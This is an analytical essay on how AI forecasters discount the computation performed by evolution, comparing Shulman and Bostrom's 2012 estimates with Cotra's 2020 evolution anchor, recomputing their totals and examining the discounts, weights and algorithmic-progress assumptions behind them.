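# How much AI forecasters discount the computation performed by evolution

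## What the discount is and which totals it is taken from

Some forecasts of artificial intelligence start from the computation performed during the evolution of human intelligence. The evolution total is the sum of the computation done by all the nervous systems that lived during that process, which took several hundred million years. Natural selection had no designer and was not aiming at intelligence. Engineers should need less computation because they can aim at intelligence and skip whatever does not serve it. The discount is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) by which their requirement would fall below the evolution total. Published discounts range from zero to 25, and a few authors would add to the total instead.

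The unit throughout is the floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on a computer. FLOP means a total number of these operations, and FLOP/s means the number per second. Both appear because one of the two main estimates is a rate and the other is a total.

The underlying argument predates both estimates. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued from the 1970s onwards that evolution's success puts machine intelligence within engineers' reach, and the philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out in premises in 2010. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguished two versions of it. In the first, evolution's success shows only that the problem is not terribly hard, so engineers will solve it by some route. In the second, engineers could repeat the process itself with genetic algorithms, which vary a population of candidate designs, score them and breed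 from the best. The second version depends on how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution, so Shulman and Bostrom tried to estimate it.

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses the same quantity for a different purpose, to forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra gives six hypotheses about the training requirement, which is the computation needed to train such a system with 2020 algorithms. She ties each to a biological quantity, such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. The hypothesis with the highest requirement is the evolution anchor, under which training takes about as much computation as all animal brains performed from the first neurons to modern humans.

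Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10 percent, but others have relied on it more heavily than that weight suggests. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, describe it as a soft upper bound, because nobody should need more computation than evolution used if human methods are at least as efficient as natural selection. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, disputes how Cotra arrived at her number but accepts that using as much computation as evolution did would very probably produce something as intelligent as humans.

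The undiscounted bound, though, is of almost no practical use. Cotra put it at 10^41 FLOP. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, compares this with the training of PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 17 orders of magnitude less. Where the estimated requirement falls in that gap depends on the discount.

### The definition

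Write d for the discount. Then:

requirement = evolution total × 10^(−d)

The discount, d, is subtracted from the exponent of evolution's total computation, so a total of 10^41 FLOP with a discount of 6 becomes 10^35 FLOP. At d = 0 engineers need as much computation as evolution used, and at d = 6 they need a millionth of it. A negative d raises the estimate to account for computation that the total leaves out.

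In the formula, the evolution total describes what brains did in the past, while the requirement describes what people could do with computers. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that critics of the anchor seldom keep these apart, although estimating the computation evolution performed calls for different methods from estimating the computation a modern imitation would need. The discount has to account for the whole difference between the two quantities, including any error in the total. If the total is three orders of magnitude too high, the discount must be three orders larger to give a correct requirement, so a discount has no definite meaning unless its total is also given.

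### Shulman and Bostrom's total: insects

Shulman and Bostrom began by excluding most of evolution. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't need to reinvent the chemistry by which cells get their energy, even though molecular evolution may account for a large part of all the selection that ever took place. If the insights that matter for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, the relevant history is less than a billion years long and the relevant population is far smaller. About 10^19 insects are alive today, compared with some 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and other cells without a nucleus).

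They then counted neurons instead of animals. A genetic algorithm usually spends most of its computation on fitness evaluation, the test that decides which variants the search keeps. For intelligence, a plausible test would simulate a brain as it develops, learns and acts, so the computation needed grows with the number of neurons. If every insect had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons alive at a time. This estimate is deliberately high, because although a honeybee has nearly 10^6 neurons, most small insects may have only a few thousand. Adding an order of magnitude for copepods (tiny aquatic crustaceans), birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals brings the count to 10^25. Humans add almost nothing to the total, since before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

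The next factor is the cost of simulating one neuron for one second, and here the estimate fans out:

- A very simple neuron model costs about 1,000 FLOP/s.
- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, costs about 1.2 million.
- Models that divide each neuron into many compartments add three or four orders of magnitude to that, for a maximum near 10^10.
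- Models that treat whole groups of neurons as a unit take two or three orders off the simple model, for a minimum near 1.

Finally, Shulman and Bostrom imagined running a billion years of evolution in a single year, which multiplies the rate by 10^9. They reported a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s.

The high end follows from the inputs, since 10^25 neurons × 10^10 FLOP/s × 10^9 is 10^44. But the least demanding neuron model listed, at 1 FLOP/s, gives a low end of 10^34, a thousand times the printed 10^31. Reaching 10^31 would require a neuron model that uses only one operation roughly every 17 minutes. Two possible explanations, both guesses, are that the saving for group-level models was subtracted twice, or that the calculation went back to insects with a thousand neurons each and left out the extra order of magnitude for other animals, which also gives 10^31.

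One remark in the paper fits the higher number, 10^34, better than the lower one, 10^31. The fastest supercomputer of the day ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, commodity computers were gaining an order of magnitude every 6.7 years, and the paper concludes that even a century of such growth would not close the gap. A century at that pace adds about 15 orders of magnitude, which would almost reach 10^31 but fall three orders short of 10^34.

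### Cotra's total: worms

Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the computation performed per second. Nearly all animals have neurons, so she dated the first ones to the split between animals and other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.

For the computation at any one moment she used nematodes, small worms that exist in enormous numbers. Estimates of their population run from 10^20 to 10^22, and she took 10^21. She gave each worm 10^4 FLOP/s. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, so this comes to slightly more than one operation per synapse per second. All the nematodes together then perform 10^25 FLOP/s, and over the whole period:

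10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra checked her use of a worm as the average ancestor against the opposite extreme, humans. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each make 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, almost as much as the worms. But there have been billions of people for only a very small fraction of this history, while the number of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed much the same. She said she had not investigated any of these inputs thoroughly and expected that more research could easily improve them.

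### The two totals in one unit

Shulman and Bostrom's figures are rates that depend on their choice of a one-year run. Spread over ten years, the same simulation would need a tenth of the speed. They blur the distinction between a rate and a total a little when they describe their FLOP/s range as concerning the number of neural computations in our evolutionary past. Multiplying the rate by the length of the run gives a total that can be compared with Cotra's. A year has about 3 × 10^7, or 10^7.5, seconds, so 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s becomes 10^38.5 to 10^51.5 FLOP. With the recomputed low end, the range starts at 10^41.5 FLOP.

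That puts the bottom of the recomputed range within half an order of magnitude of Cotra's total. At one operation per neuron per second, 10^25 neurons perform 10^25 FLOP/s, which is also her figure for the nematodes. The remaining half order comes from counting a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds, instead of 10^16 seconds. The agreement matters little because it holds only for the neuron model that needs the least computation on Shulman and Bostrom's list.

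The other ten orders of magnitude in the recomputed range come entirely from the choice of neuron model, not from estimates of how many animals lived or how long evolution took. Someone who starts from 10^51.5 and takes off ten orders may only have replaced an elaborate neuron model with a crude one, without assuming any improvement on natural selection.

The same discount thus leaves very different requirements, depending on where it starts:

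| Evolution total (FLOP) | Left after a discount of 5 | Left after a discount of 10 | Discount needed to reach 10^35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^38.5 (Shulman and Bostrom, low end as printed) | 10^33.5 | 10^28.5 | 3.5 |
| 10^41 (Cotra) | 10^36 | 10^31 | 6 |
| 10^41.5 (Shulman and Bostrom, low end recomputed) | 10^36.5 | 10^31.5 | 6.5 |
| 10^51.5 (Shulman and Bostrom, high end) | 10^46.5 | 10^41.5 | 16.5 |

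Taking ten orders of magnitude off the high-end total of 10^51.5 leaves 10^41.5, which is still more than Cotra's undiscounted 10^41. Adding 10.5, the difference between the exponents, converts a discount on Cotra's total into the equivalent discount on the high-end total. Six orders off Cotra's total and 16.5 orders off the high-end total therefore both imply a requirement of 10^35, but a reader who saw only the discounts would think the second author was far more optimistic.

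### Misquotations of the 2020 figure

The 10^41 total is sometimes misquoted. In Cotra's own account, it is both the result of the multiplication and the median she lists for the hypothesis. Astral Codex Ten's 2022 post *Biological Anchors* gives the same total but changes the inputs to 10^20 animals at 10^5 FLOP/s each, and the changes cancel out. The blog's 2026 follow-up, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the anchor at 10^45, and a figure of 10^43 also circulates in online arguments about the report.

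The figure 10^45 is legitimate as a cautious upper bound on evolution's computation. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil looked for a bound that would hold however brains work. He started from the energy that the Earth can radiate and the Landauer limit, which is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. He then reduced the result by many orders of magnitude, because brains use far more energy than that minimum and evolution accounts for only a small part of the energy, and chose about 10^45 FLOP as a safe upper bound. Ahuja and Schmidt list this figure in a column of updated evolution anchors, a few rows below Cotra's 10^41, so a reader could easily confuse the two. It is unclear whether the blog got the figure that way.

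Ahuja and Schmidt also recalculated the upper bound, replacing the theoretical minimum with the rates at which a human brain and a whole human body turn energy into computation. This gave 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP, respectively. Both are slightly below the 10^41 estimate they should cap, which is a fair indication of how loose all these figures are. Still, the difference between 10^41 and the misquoted 10^45 is large enough to matter. A discount of six orders of magnitude leaves 10^39 FLOP from the misquoted total, ten thousand times the 10^35 it leaves from the correct one.

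### Three savings that are easy to count twice

Forecasters who discount the total may have any of three savings in mind. The total can be thought of as the number of trials multiplied by the computation each trial requires, where a trial is one animal living and either reproducing or failing to.

A more efficient search needs fewer trials. Shulman and Bostrom list ways in which natural selection, viewed as a method for producing intelligence, wastes trials. It keeps generating mutations that have always been lethal, and it doesn't exploit the statistical similarity between the effects of different mutations. It gets stuck on designs that no small change improves, where a human would notice and move on. Much of the selection is also for traits with no bearing on intelligence, such as those involved in the ongoing contest between immune systems and parasites.

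A cheaper fitness evaluation cuts the cost of each trial and leaves their number alone. Shulman and Bostrom raise this separately, after they have discussed the inefficiencies of the search. Testing whether a simulated creature is competent might take far fewer operations than simulating every neuron in its head for its whole natural life. (The test also needs some environment to take place in, a cost that neither total includes.)

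If a search needs a hundredth of the trials and each trial takes a thousandth of the computation, the discount is 2 + 3 = 5 orders of magnitude. Adding the two savings works only if they are independent, and they may not be. A shorter test is likely to be noisier, and a noisy test eliminates some good variants by chance, so the search needs more trials. Cotra mentions "less noisy fitness signals" as one way to improve on evolution. This saving belongs with the search rather than with the evaluation of each trial, because a cleaner signal reduces the number of trials needed.

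Algorithmic progress is the fall, year by year, in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cotra tied her training requirement to the architectures and algorithms of 2020 and let it decline afterwards in a separate step of the model. With g for the orders of magnitude gained per year, her procedure amounts to:

requirement in year t = evolution total × 10^(−d) × 10^(−g × (t − 2020))

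So d covers only what engineers with 2020 methods could save compared with evolution, and g covers everything they learned later. Yudkowsky (2021) makes a related point in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He treats the computing power needed for AI as a function of how much people know about cognition, though he thinks we know almost nothing about that function. On that view, a discount is incomplete unless it specifies the date of the knowledge it assumes.

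The double count happens when a forecaster estimates how much the engineers of 2026 could beat evolution by, enters that margin as d, and then lets the model subtract six years of progress as well. In Cotra's model this would add a small error of 0.6 to 0.9 orders of magnitude, because she assumed that the requirement halves every two to three years. But the 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, estimates the actual gain at about threefold a year and attributes most of the error in her forecast to her slower rate. At threefold a year, six years of progress come to nearly three orders of magnitude, which is as much as some forecasters' entire discount.

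## Shulman and Bostrom: a saving of anywhere from 5 to 25 orders of magnitude

Shulman and Bostrom call the case for repeating evolution on computers the "argument from evolutionary algorithms". It goes as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to run genetic algorithms that recreate, on a human timescale, all the optimisation that natural selection performed in our evolutionary past.
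4. Therefore, before long, people running genetic algorithms will get results comparable to some of evolution's, including systems with human-level intelligence.

Nobody in this debate disputes that evolution produced human intelligence. Whether doing so was non-hard is more difficult to judge than it looks, because every civilisation that asks will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however rarely that happens elsewhere. The discount applies to the premise about fast computers.

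That premise concerns an amount of optimisation, which is different from a number of operations. If a well-designed search achieves as much as natural selection did with a thousandth of the computation, then a thousandth is all the engineers need. So the premise can't be judged from hardware trends alone. Write R for the exponent of the speed needed to replay a billion years of evolution in one year, before any discount. If the fastest machines start from the 10^16 FLOP/s of Japan's K computer, the record holder in 2012, and gain an order of magnitude every 6.7 years, then:

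years after 2012 = 6.7 × (R − 16 − d)

Each order of magnitude of discount, d, brings the date forward by 6.7 years. Shulman and Bostrom's range for R runs from 31 to 44, so the date would be uncertain by 87 years even if the discount were known exactly.

### What an engineer could avoid

The argument for a large discount is that natural selection has inefficiencies, all of which Shulman and Bostrom think an engineer could avoid fairly easily.

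The most basic reason is that natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which isn't always intelligence. Parasites and immune systems, for example, can evolve against each other indefinitely without either side getting smarter. Biologists call this a Red Queen's race, and a programmer who wants intelligence can avoid it by leaving parasites out.

Even where smarter animals do better at finding food or avoiding danger, they may not leave more offspring, because intelligence takes energy and often slows maturation. Shulman gave some rough numbers in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, so doubling its size would bring that to about 40 percent, a serious handicap in a famine. Based on the modest correlation between brain size and cognitive ability in people today, the doubling would raise ability by about two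 standard deviations. He also described how selection on other traits can limit selection on intelligence. New harmful mutations appear in every generation, and the more they affect survival, the faster selection removes them. If malaria kills more people than slightly worse planning does, mutations that weaken resistance to malaria disappear sooner than those that impair the brain.

Deadly environments make this worse. A brain that learns helps an animal only if the animal lives long enough to use what it has learned. Where most animals die young, a creature that matures fast and acts on instinct may do better. In the interview, Shulman compared this with training AI models. He applied DeepMind's "Chinchilla" result, which relates the size of a model to the amount of data it should learn from, to a brain of human size and concluded that the ideal education would last millions of years. The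 compute needed for a training run grows roughly in proportion to its length, but an animal's chance of surviving childhood falls exponentially as childhood gets longer.

When selection for intelligence is weak, the delays also accumulate. An innovation that gives a small advantage spreads slowly, and until it is common, later innovations that build on it have fewer chances to appear.

Natural selection can't leave a local optimum, a design better than all its near neighbours, because it can't accept several unhelpful steps to reach a much better design beyond them. An engineer can make the search explore more widely. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest a smooth series of increasingly difficult intelligence tests, so that partial progress earns a reward.

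Lethal mutations recur because evolution keeps no record of what failed. In the interview, Shulman gave the example of a mutation that causes fatal childhood cancer, which natural selection may test a billion times. A program could store the result and skip the repeats. It could also use statistical similarities between mutations. If several changes to the same part of a design all turn out badly, the program can estimate, without running a full test, that a similar change will probably turn out badly too.

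These inefficiencies overlap, so the number of them doesn't show how large the discount should be. Irrelevant traits, the biological burden of brains and early death all weaken selection for intelligence, and a programmer who scores candidates on intelligence alone largely removes all three at once.

### Tests shorter than a lifetime

Fitness evaluations that need less computation would provide a separate saving. A test of competence could be far shorter than a natural lifetime, just as an employer can learn something useful about an applicant without watching an entire career. Shulman and Bostrom note that AI programs already worked in very abstract settings, such as symbolic mathematics and simple games, where a trial can be short and the surroundings take little computation to simulate.

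A sceptic could reply that general intelligence evolves only in a world as rich as the real one. The tests would then need more computation, because engineers would have to compute a physically realistic environment and evolution did not. Simulating everything down to microscopic physics would be infeasible. Giving the creatures robot bodies wouldn't help much either, since the search would then run at the speed of the physical world and might take millions of years.

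Shulman and Bostrom find this too pessimistic. They doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that most resembles nature, and they would build one that rewards abstract reasoning over fast instincts or excellent eyesight. Their argument is plausible, but it depends on what engineers might manage to design. Shulman and Bostrom cite no experiment in which a short test in an artificial environment selected for general intelligence.

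### What "5 or 10 or 25" means

Shulman and Bostrom infer from these inefficiencies that engineers could plausibly trim "many orders of magnitude" from the range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. They say it is hard to find a basis for even a rough estimate of how many. For all they know, "the efficiency savings could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude".

Shulman and Bostrom say that large efficiency gains are "almost certainly possible", but they explicitly decline to estimate how large. They don't derive the figures of 5, 10 and 25 orders of magnitude from the inefficiencies they list, give them probabilities, or present 5 as a minimum or 25 as a maximum. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the figures as low, middle and high estimates, to average them, or to take 10 as a best guess because it is in the middle.

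The 25-order saving can be checked against Cotra's estimate that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Taking 25 orders of magnitude off 10^31 FLOP/s leaves 10^6 FLOP/s, so a machine running at that speed would evolve human-level intelligence in a year, using about 10^13.5 operations. It is very hard to believe that the whole search would need less computation than one brain performs in a twentieth of a second, because the search has to test at least one intelligent creature. Starting from the corrected low end, 10^34 FLOP/s, raises the total to about half a minute of one brain's computation, which is hardly more believable.

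The same saving is less strange when applied to the high-end estimate. It leaves 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10^26.5 operations over the year, around a hundred times the training computation of Google's PaLM. Much of the high-end total comes from its detailed neuron model, so a discount of 25 orders of magnitude is credible, if at all, only as a combination of a better search and a neuron model that needs much less computation.

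Shulman and Bostrom also say the argument needs "perhaps as many as thirty orders of magnitude". They don't show how they got this figure, but it is presumably the gap between 10^44 and the K computer's 10^16, which is 28 orders of magnitude. Even the largest saving they mention, 25 orders of magnitude, would therefore have left the most demanding version of the project three orders of magnitude out of reach in 2012.

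### Would a century of Moore's law be enough?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though people often use the name for the growth of computing power in general. If that growth continued at its 2012 pace, the fastest machine would reach the printed low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range after a century and six months.

Shulman and Bostrom allow that more hardware, specialised hardware or longer runs could add a few more orders of magnitude. Running the search for ten years instead of one would reach the printed low end, and the same measures might just cover the shortfall of three orders of magnitude at the corrected low end. Their claim that a century would not be enough is secure only towards the high end, where a shortfall of 13 orders would remain.

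The formula also shows what the three illustrative savings would do. The table gives the year in which the fastest computer could complete the search in a one-year run, assuming that growth continues at the 2012 pace:

| Discount (orders of magnitude) | From 10^31 FLOP/s (low end as printed) | From 10^34 FLOP/s (low end recomputed) | From 10^44 FLOP/s (high end) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2113 | 2133 | 2200 |
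| 5 | 2079 | 2099 | 2166 |
| 10 | 2046 | 2066 | 2133 |
| 25 | before 2012 | before 2012 | 2032 |

Depending on the assumptions, computers were already fast enough when the paper appeared or won't be until the end of the next century. The premise about fast computers is therefore of little use until the discount is known. The dates aren't forecasts, since nobody can count on steady growth for so long.

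These figures also give some reason to question the paper's conclusion, where Shulman and Bostrom doubt that engineers could reduce the requirement by enough for the argument to succeed. According to them, Moravec and Chalmers think human-level AI is feasible within this century. By 2100 the 2012 pace would add 13 orders of magnitude of computation, so the discount would need to be about 2 orders of magnitude for the printed low end of the requirement, 5 for the corrected low end and 15 for the high end. Someone who thinks the saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude has no obvious reason to doubt that it reaches 5. The doubt makes more sense if "before long" means a few decades, if Moore's law ends early, or if the search needs detailed neurons. Shulman and Bostrom don't say which they mean.

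Without an estimate of the discount, Shulman and Bostrom fall back on the version of the evolutionary argument based on problem difficulty. It replaces the premise about fast computers with the claim that what was non-hard for evolution should not be extremely difficult for engineers. But confidence in that claim has to rest on evidence from outside evolution, such as the record of AI research. And, as they point out, a person with enough confidence in engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because engineers that good could solve problems that were extremely hard for evolution. Very large discounts have much the same drawback, because the more orders of magnitude a forecaster removes on the strength of human ingenuity, the less the forecast depends on the estimate of evolution's computation.

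### Before and after 2012

The idea that engineers could beat evolution was well established by then, but the earlier versions that Shulman and Bostrom cite seem to have included no estimate of the computation saved. They quote Moravec (1976), who compared intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. The analogy supports the idea that engineers can succeed by a different route, but it doesn't show how their effort would compare with evolution's.

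Shulman and Bostrom cite Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, for his 2008 view that people could repeat evolution's progress in far less time and with less computation, partly because nervous systems are less than a billion years old. Legg accepted that evolution's full resources were far out of reach. He also saw promise in judging candidates by a smooth range of pure intelligence tests, an idea Shulman and Bostrom include in their list of improvements.

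In *What is Thought?* (2004), Eric Baum estimated very roughly that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived, and argued that this was too few trials for evolution to have searched the possible genomes by brute force. (If bacteria count as creatures, the lower figure is smaller than the number alive today.) Baum also thought that some progress relevant to AI came before nervous systems, because the organisation of the genome is itself a useful representation for an evolutionary search. If he is right, an estimate that starts at the first neurons omits work that engineers would have to do themselves or find a way around.

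Bostrom returned to the subject in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he wrote that genetic programs guided by an intelligent human should match evolution's result "with far greater efficiency" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*). The book leaves open whether the gain is five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

Shulman's slides for an undated talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are relatively hard for evolution and relatively easy for modern civilisation. Humans have theory, planning and foresight, while evolution has large populations and a great deal of time. Shulman notes that the speedup from intelligent search "may vary by problem", so there may be no single figure for the saving, and success with supersonic flight is weak evidence about how large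 the speedup would be for intelligence.

Shulman came closest to giving a number in the 2023 interview. He repeated some of the savings from the 2012 list and added gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each connection would affect performance, and it keeps what the network has learned instead of compressing everything into "a little DNA" for the next generation. He said that such simple methods would save orders of magnitude compared with brute-force evolution, but he didn't say how many.

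Shulman did describe the rough prior he would have held in the 2000s, which was spread fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude, with some weight on AI arriving at 10^25 operations, some at 10^30 and some at 10^35. Those requirements correspond to discounts of 16, 11 and 6 orders of magnitude from Cotra's total of 10^41, or 26.5, 21.5 and 16.5 from the high end of the 2012 range. The conversion is loose, because Shulman was thinking of AI by any route and called the prior vague. Still, a forecaster can calculate with this prior, unlike with "5 or 10 or 25". A roughly uniform prior puts half of the probability in the first half of the remaining orders of magnitude. Shulman expected growth in AI training over the following decade to cover about half the distance to evolution with the simple savings applied, so he gave a similarly large share of his credence to AI arriving in that decade.

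## Cotra's 2020 report: no deduction at the median

Shulman and Bostrom were assessing an argument, so they did not need to specify how much computation could be saved. Cotra needed a figure because she was building a model that calculates dates. She set the median discount for the evolution anchor at zero, although she thought there were fairly straightforward ways to improve on natural selection, and she called part of her reasoning "an easy fudge". Zero is only the median of a very wide distribution, and the evolution anchor is one of six hypotheses in the report. Other parts of the report include discounts under different names.

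### What the evolution anchor assumes

For each of her six hypotheses, Cotra works out what would follow if its biological quantity were the best guide, whether or not she finds that likely. For the evolution anchor, she supposes that our architectures (the layouts of neural networks) and optimisation algorithms (the procedures that adjust the networks during training) will be "about as efficient as natural selection".

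Cotra thought a transformative model would probably need some ability that evolution had selected for over a long time. Her main candidate was learning new skills quickly, which the models of 2020 did badly. For example, OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (fragments of text), which would take a person about 3,000 years to read. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon write a much better learning procedure by hand. She expected them to use meta-learning instead, in which an ordinary training procedure searches for a model with its own, better way of learning.

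The evolution anchor assumes that human ingenuity does very little to shorten that search, so training takes about as much computation as simulating natural selection from something like a randomly connected network of a few dozen neurons.

This is more pessimistic than the phrase about equal efficiency suggests, because engineers already have gradient descent. Cotra wrote that believing the hypothesis means believing our optimisation algorithms will be less efficient than stochastic gradient descent, the commonly used version that processes data in small batches. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible if gradient descent can handle language and games but fails to find human-like learning. She wrote that this could happen if, for example, there were astronomically many bad local optima and every method researchers tried got stuck in one.

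### How wide the distribution is

To build the distribution, Cotra started with her uncertainty about the inputs to the total, such as the number of worms and the computation in each, and about how modern architectures compare with brains. She then multiplied the result by a second distribution, with a median of zero orders of magnitude, a standard deviation of about five and a longer tail on the low side. This second distribution in effect gives probabilities for the discount, d.

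Large discounts are still quite possible because the standard deviation is five orders of magnitude. If the curve were symmetrical, the chance of a discount of six or more orders of magnitude would be about 12 percent, and the strongest skew that this family of curves allows would raise it to about 16 percent. The skew has little effect on the average discount, which can be at most about one order of magnitude. Uncertainty about the worms and the other inputs widens the final distribution further.

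Cotra based the figure of five on her beliefs about algorithmic progress, not on a study of evolution. She used the same spread for the lifetime anchor, the hypothesis that training takes about as much computation as the human brain performs while a person grows up.

For the first step, Cotra says she compared architectures with brains using a distribution from earlier in the report, which is centred on a model that needs ten times as much computation as the brain. Including that factor of ten would make the median 10^42 FLOP. She gives 10^41, so she presumably kept the width of the distribution but left out the factor of ten.

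A median deduction of zero also means that half of the distribution lies above 10^41. If the evolution anchor is the right guide, engineers are as likely to need more computation than evolution used as to need less. Cotra's own opinion was more favourable to engineers.

### Why she left the median alone

Cotra named two inefficiencies in natural selection. First, population size depends on how many animals an ecological niche can support. Nothing keeps it near the minimum needed to evolve intelligence, and she thought it was probably far larger than that. Second, natural fitness signals are noisy, and an artificial environment could reduce the noise.

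Cotra put no number on either saving. Reducing the population from 10^21 worms to 10^18 would lower her total to 10^38 FLOP if the search took no longer. But a smaller population tries fewer variants in each generation, so the search might take longer.

Cotra also had evidence from machine learning. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, with about 10^23 FLOP. She estimated that all the animals alive at one time together perform more computation than that in a small fraction of a second. She argued that if training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny jellyfish-like creatures.

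The example shows that some difficult skills need far less computation than evolution's total would suggest. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because evolution's computation also went into keeping about 10^21 animals alive at any moment, while AlphaStar only had to play StarCraft II.

Cotra did not lower the median, for several reasons. She had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other and wanted to keep the report simple. She also thought the total might be too low. It leaves out whatever came before true neurons, and simulating the DNA of early animals with very few neurons might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. Correcting for this would have taken time, so she compensated by not deducting the computation that engineers could save, a shortcut she called a fudge.

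In the notation used so far, the fudge sets d equal to the engineers' saving minus an increase for omitted computation, and assumes that the two cancel. The report doesn't show that they are similar in size. If the saving were six orders of magnitude and the increase were one, the discount would be five. If the saving were one and the increase were six, engineers would need 10^46 FLOP.

Cotra also wanted the evolution anchor to stay above her "long horizon" hypothesis, in which a network slightly larger than the brain learns by gradient descent and gets feedback only after months or years of simulated experience. The median for that hypothesis is 10^38 FLOP, three orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. A discount of more than three orders of magnitude would have put the evolution anchor, which assumes poor optimisation methods, below a hypothesis that assumes good ones, and she found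 that strange.

This is a sensible way to keep the hypotheses distinct, but it isn't evidence about how efficient natural selection was. Someone convinced that engineers could save six orders of magnitude of computation could leave the evolution anchor unchanged and give it less weight, because other hypotheses already cover the lower requirements.

Finally, she expected some machine learning researchers to argue that training would take substantially more computation than all animal brains performed. She disagreed, but thought this hypothesis should give their view substantial weight.

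Cotra did adjust the lifetime anchor, her lowest hypothesis. She raised its median by three orders of magnitude, partly because existing models needed far more experience than a person gets, and called the amount somewhat arbitrary. This allowed for the shortcomings of human engineering, but she did not lower the evolution anchor, her highest hypothesis, to allow for engineering's advantages. Both choices make her forecast more cautious.

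### Where the 10 percent comes from

Cotra calculated the evolution anchor's weight of 10 percent by subtracting one probability from another. She gave a probability of about 90 percent that the evolution anchor or a hypothesis requiring less computation would work with 2020 methods, and about 80 percent that the long horizon hypothesis or one requiring less computation would.

Because the evolution anchor's weight is a remainder, it is sensitive to the other two figures. Cotra could see how someone might put the 80 percent closer to one third, which would raise the anchor's weight to about 57 percent if the 90 percent stayed the same. She also thought it defensible to allow 25 percent, instead of 10, for the possibility that every hypothesis is too low, which would then lower the weight to about 42 percent. By her own standards, then, a reasonable person could give the evolution anchor four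 or five times the weight she did.

The table lists all six hypotheses. In the short, medium and long horizon hypotheses, a network of roughly brain size gets useful feedback after seconds or minutes, hours or days, and months or years, respectively. The last two columns show how Cotra expected each requirement to fall after 2020.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude below 10^41 | Halving time | Total room to fall (orders of magnitude) |
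|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 10^28 | 13 | 3.5 years | 2 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 10 | 3 years | 2 |
| Genome anchor | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 7.5 | 3 years | 3 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 6.5 | 2 years | 3 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 3 | 2 years | 4 |
| Evolution anchor | 10% | 10^41 | 0 | 2 years | 5 |
| None of these is enough | 10% | | | | |

If each hypothesis is treated as a single point at its median, the middle of the whole range falls on the medium horizon hypothesis. Cotra's overall central estimate is therefore about 6.5 orders of magnitude below evolution's total. She based the medium horizon figure on the size of the brain and how data requirements grow with network size, not on a comparison of engineers with natural selection. But it would be wrong to cite her as expecting AI to take as much computation as evolution did.

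The weights also imply at least a 15 percent chance that engineers with 2020 methods would need more computation than evolution used, which limits how far the evolution anchor can serve as an upper bound. Half of the anchor's 10 percent weight lies above 10^41 FLOP, as does the 10 percent assigned to "none of these".

In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra called the weights the most subjective part of the exercise and said that nearly all the criticism she had received was about them. Some critics thought the lifetime anchor would turn out to be right, and others thought that anything using less computation than evolution probably wouldn't work. She had started with equal weights, which gave a median date similar to that from her final weights.

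### Cameras and eyes, solar panels and leaves

Cotra had one source that directly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts, a document of about eight pages by Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Astral Codex Ten observed in 2022 that intuitions on the question conflict, because a designer should do better than blind chance, yet many biological processes are still far beyond human technology.

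In the interview with Filan, Cotra gave two examples. Eyes have many more megapixels than cameras, are more compact and take less energy to make. Solar panels turn sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves do, but cost far more to manufacture. Cotra reports that Christiano's comparisons found human artefacts tend to be about one to three orders of magnitude worse than natural ones in energy consumption and about three to five orders of magnitude worse in manufacturing cost.

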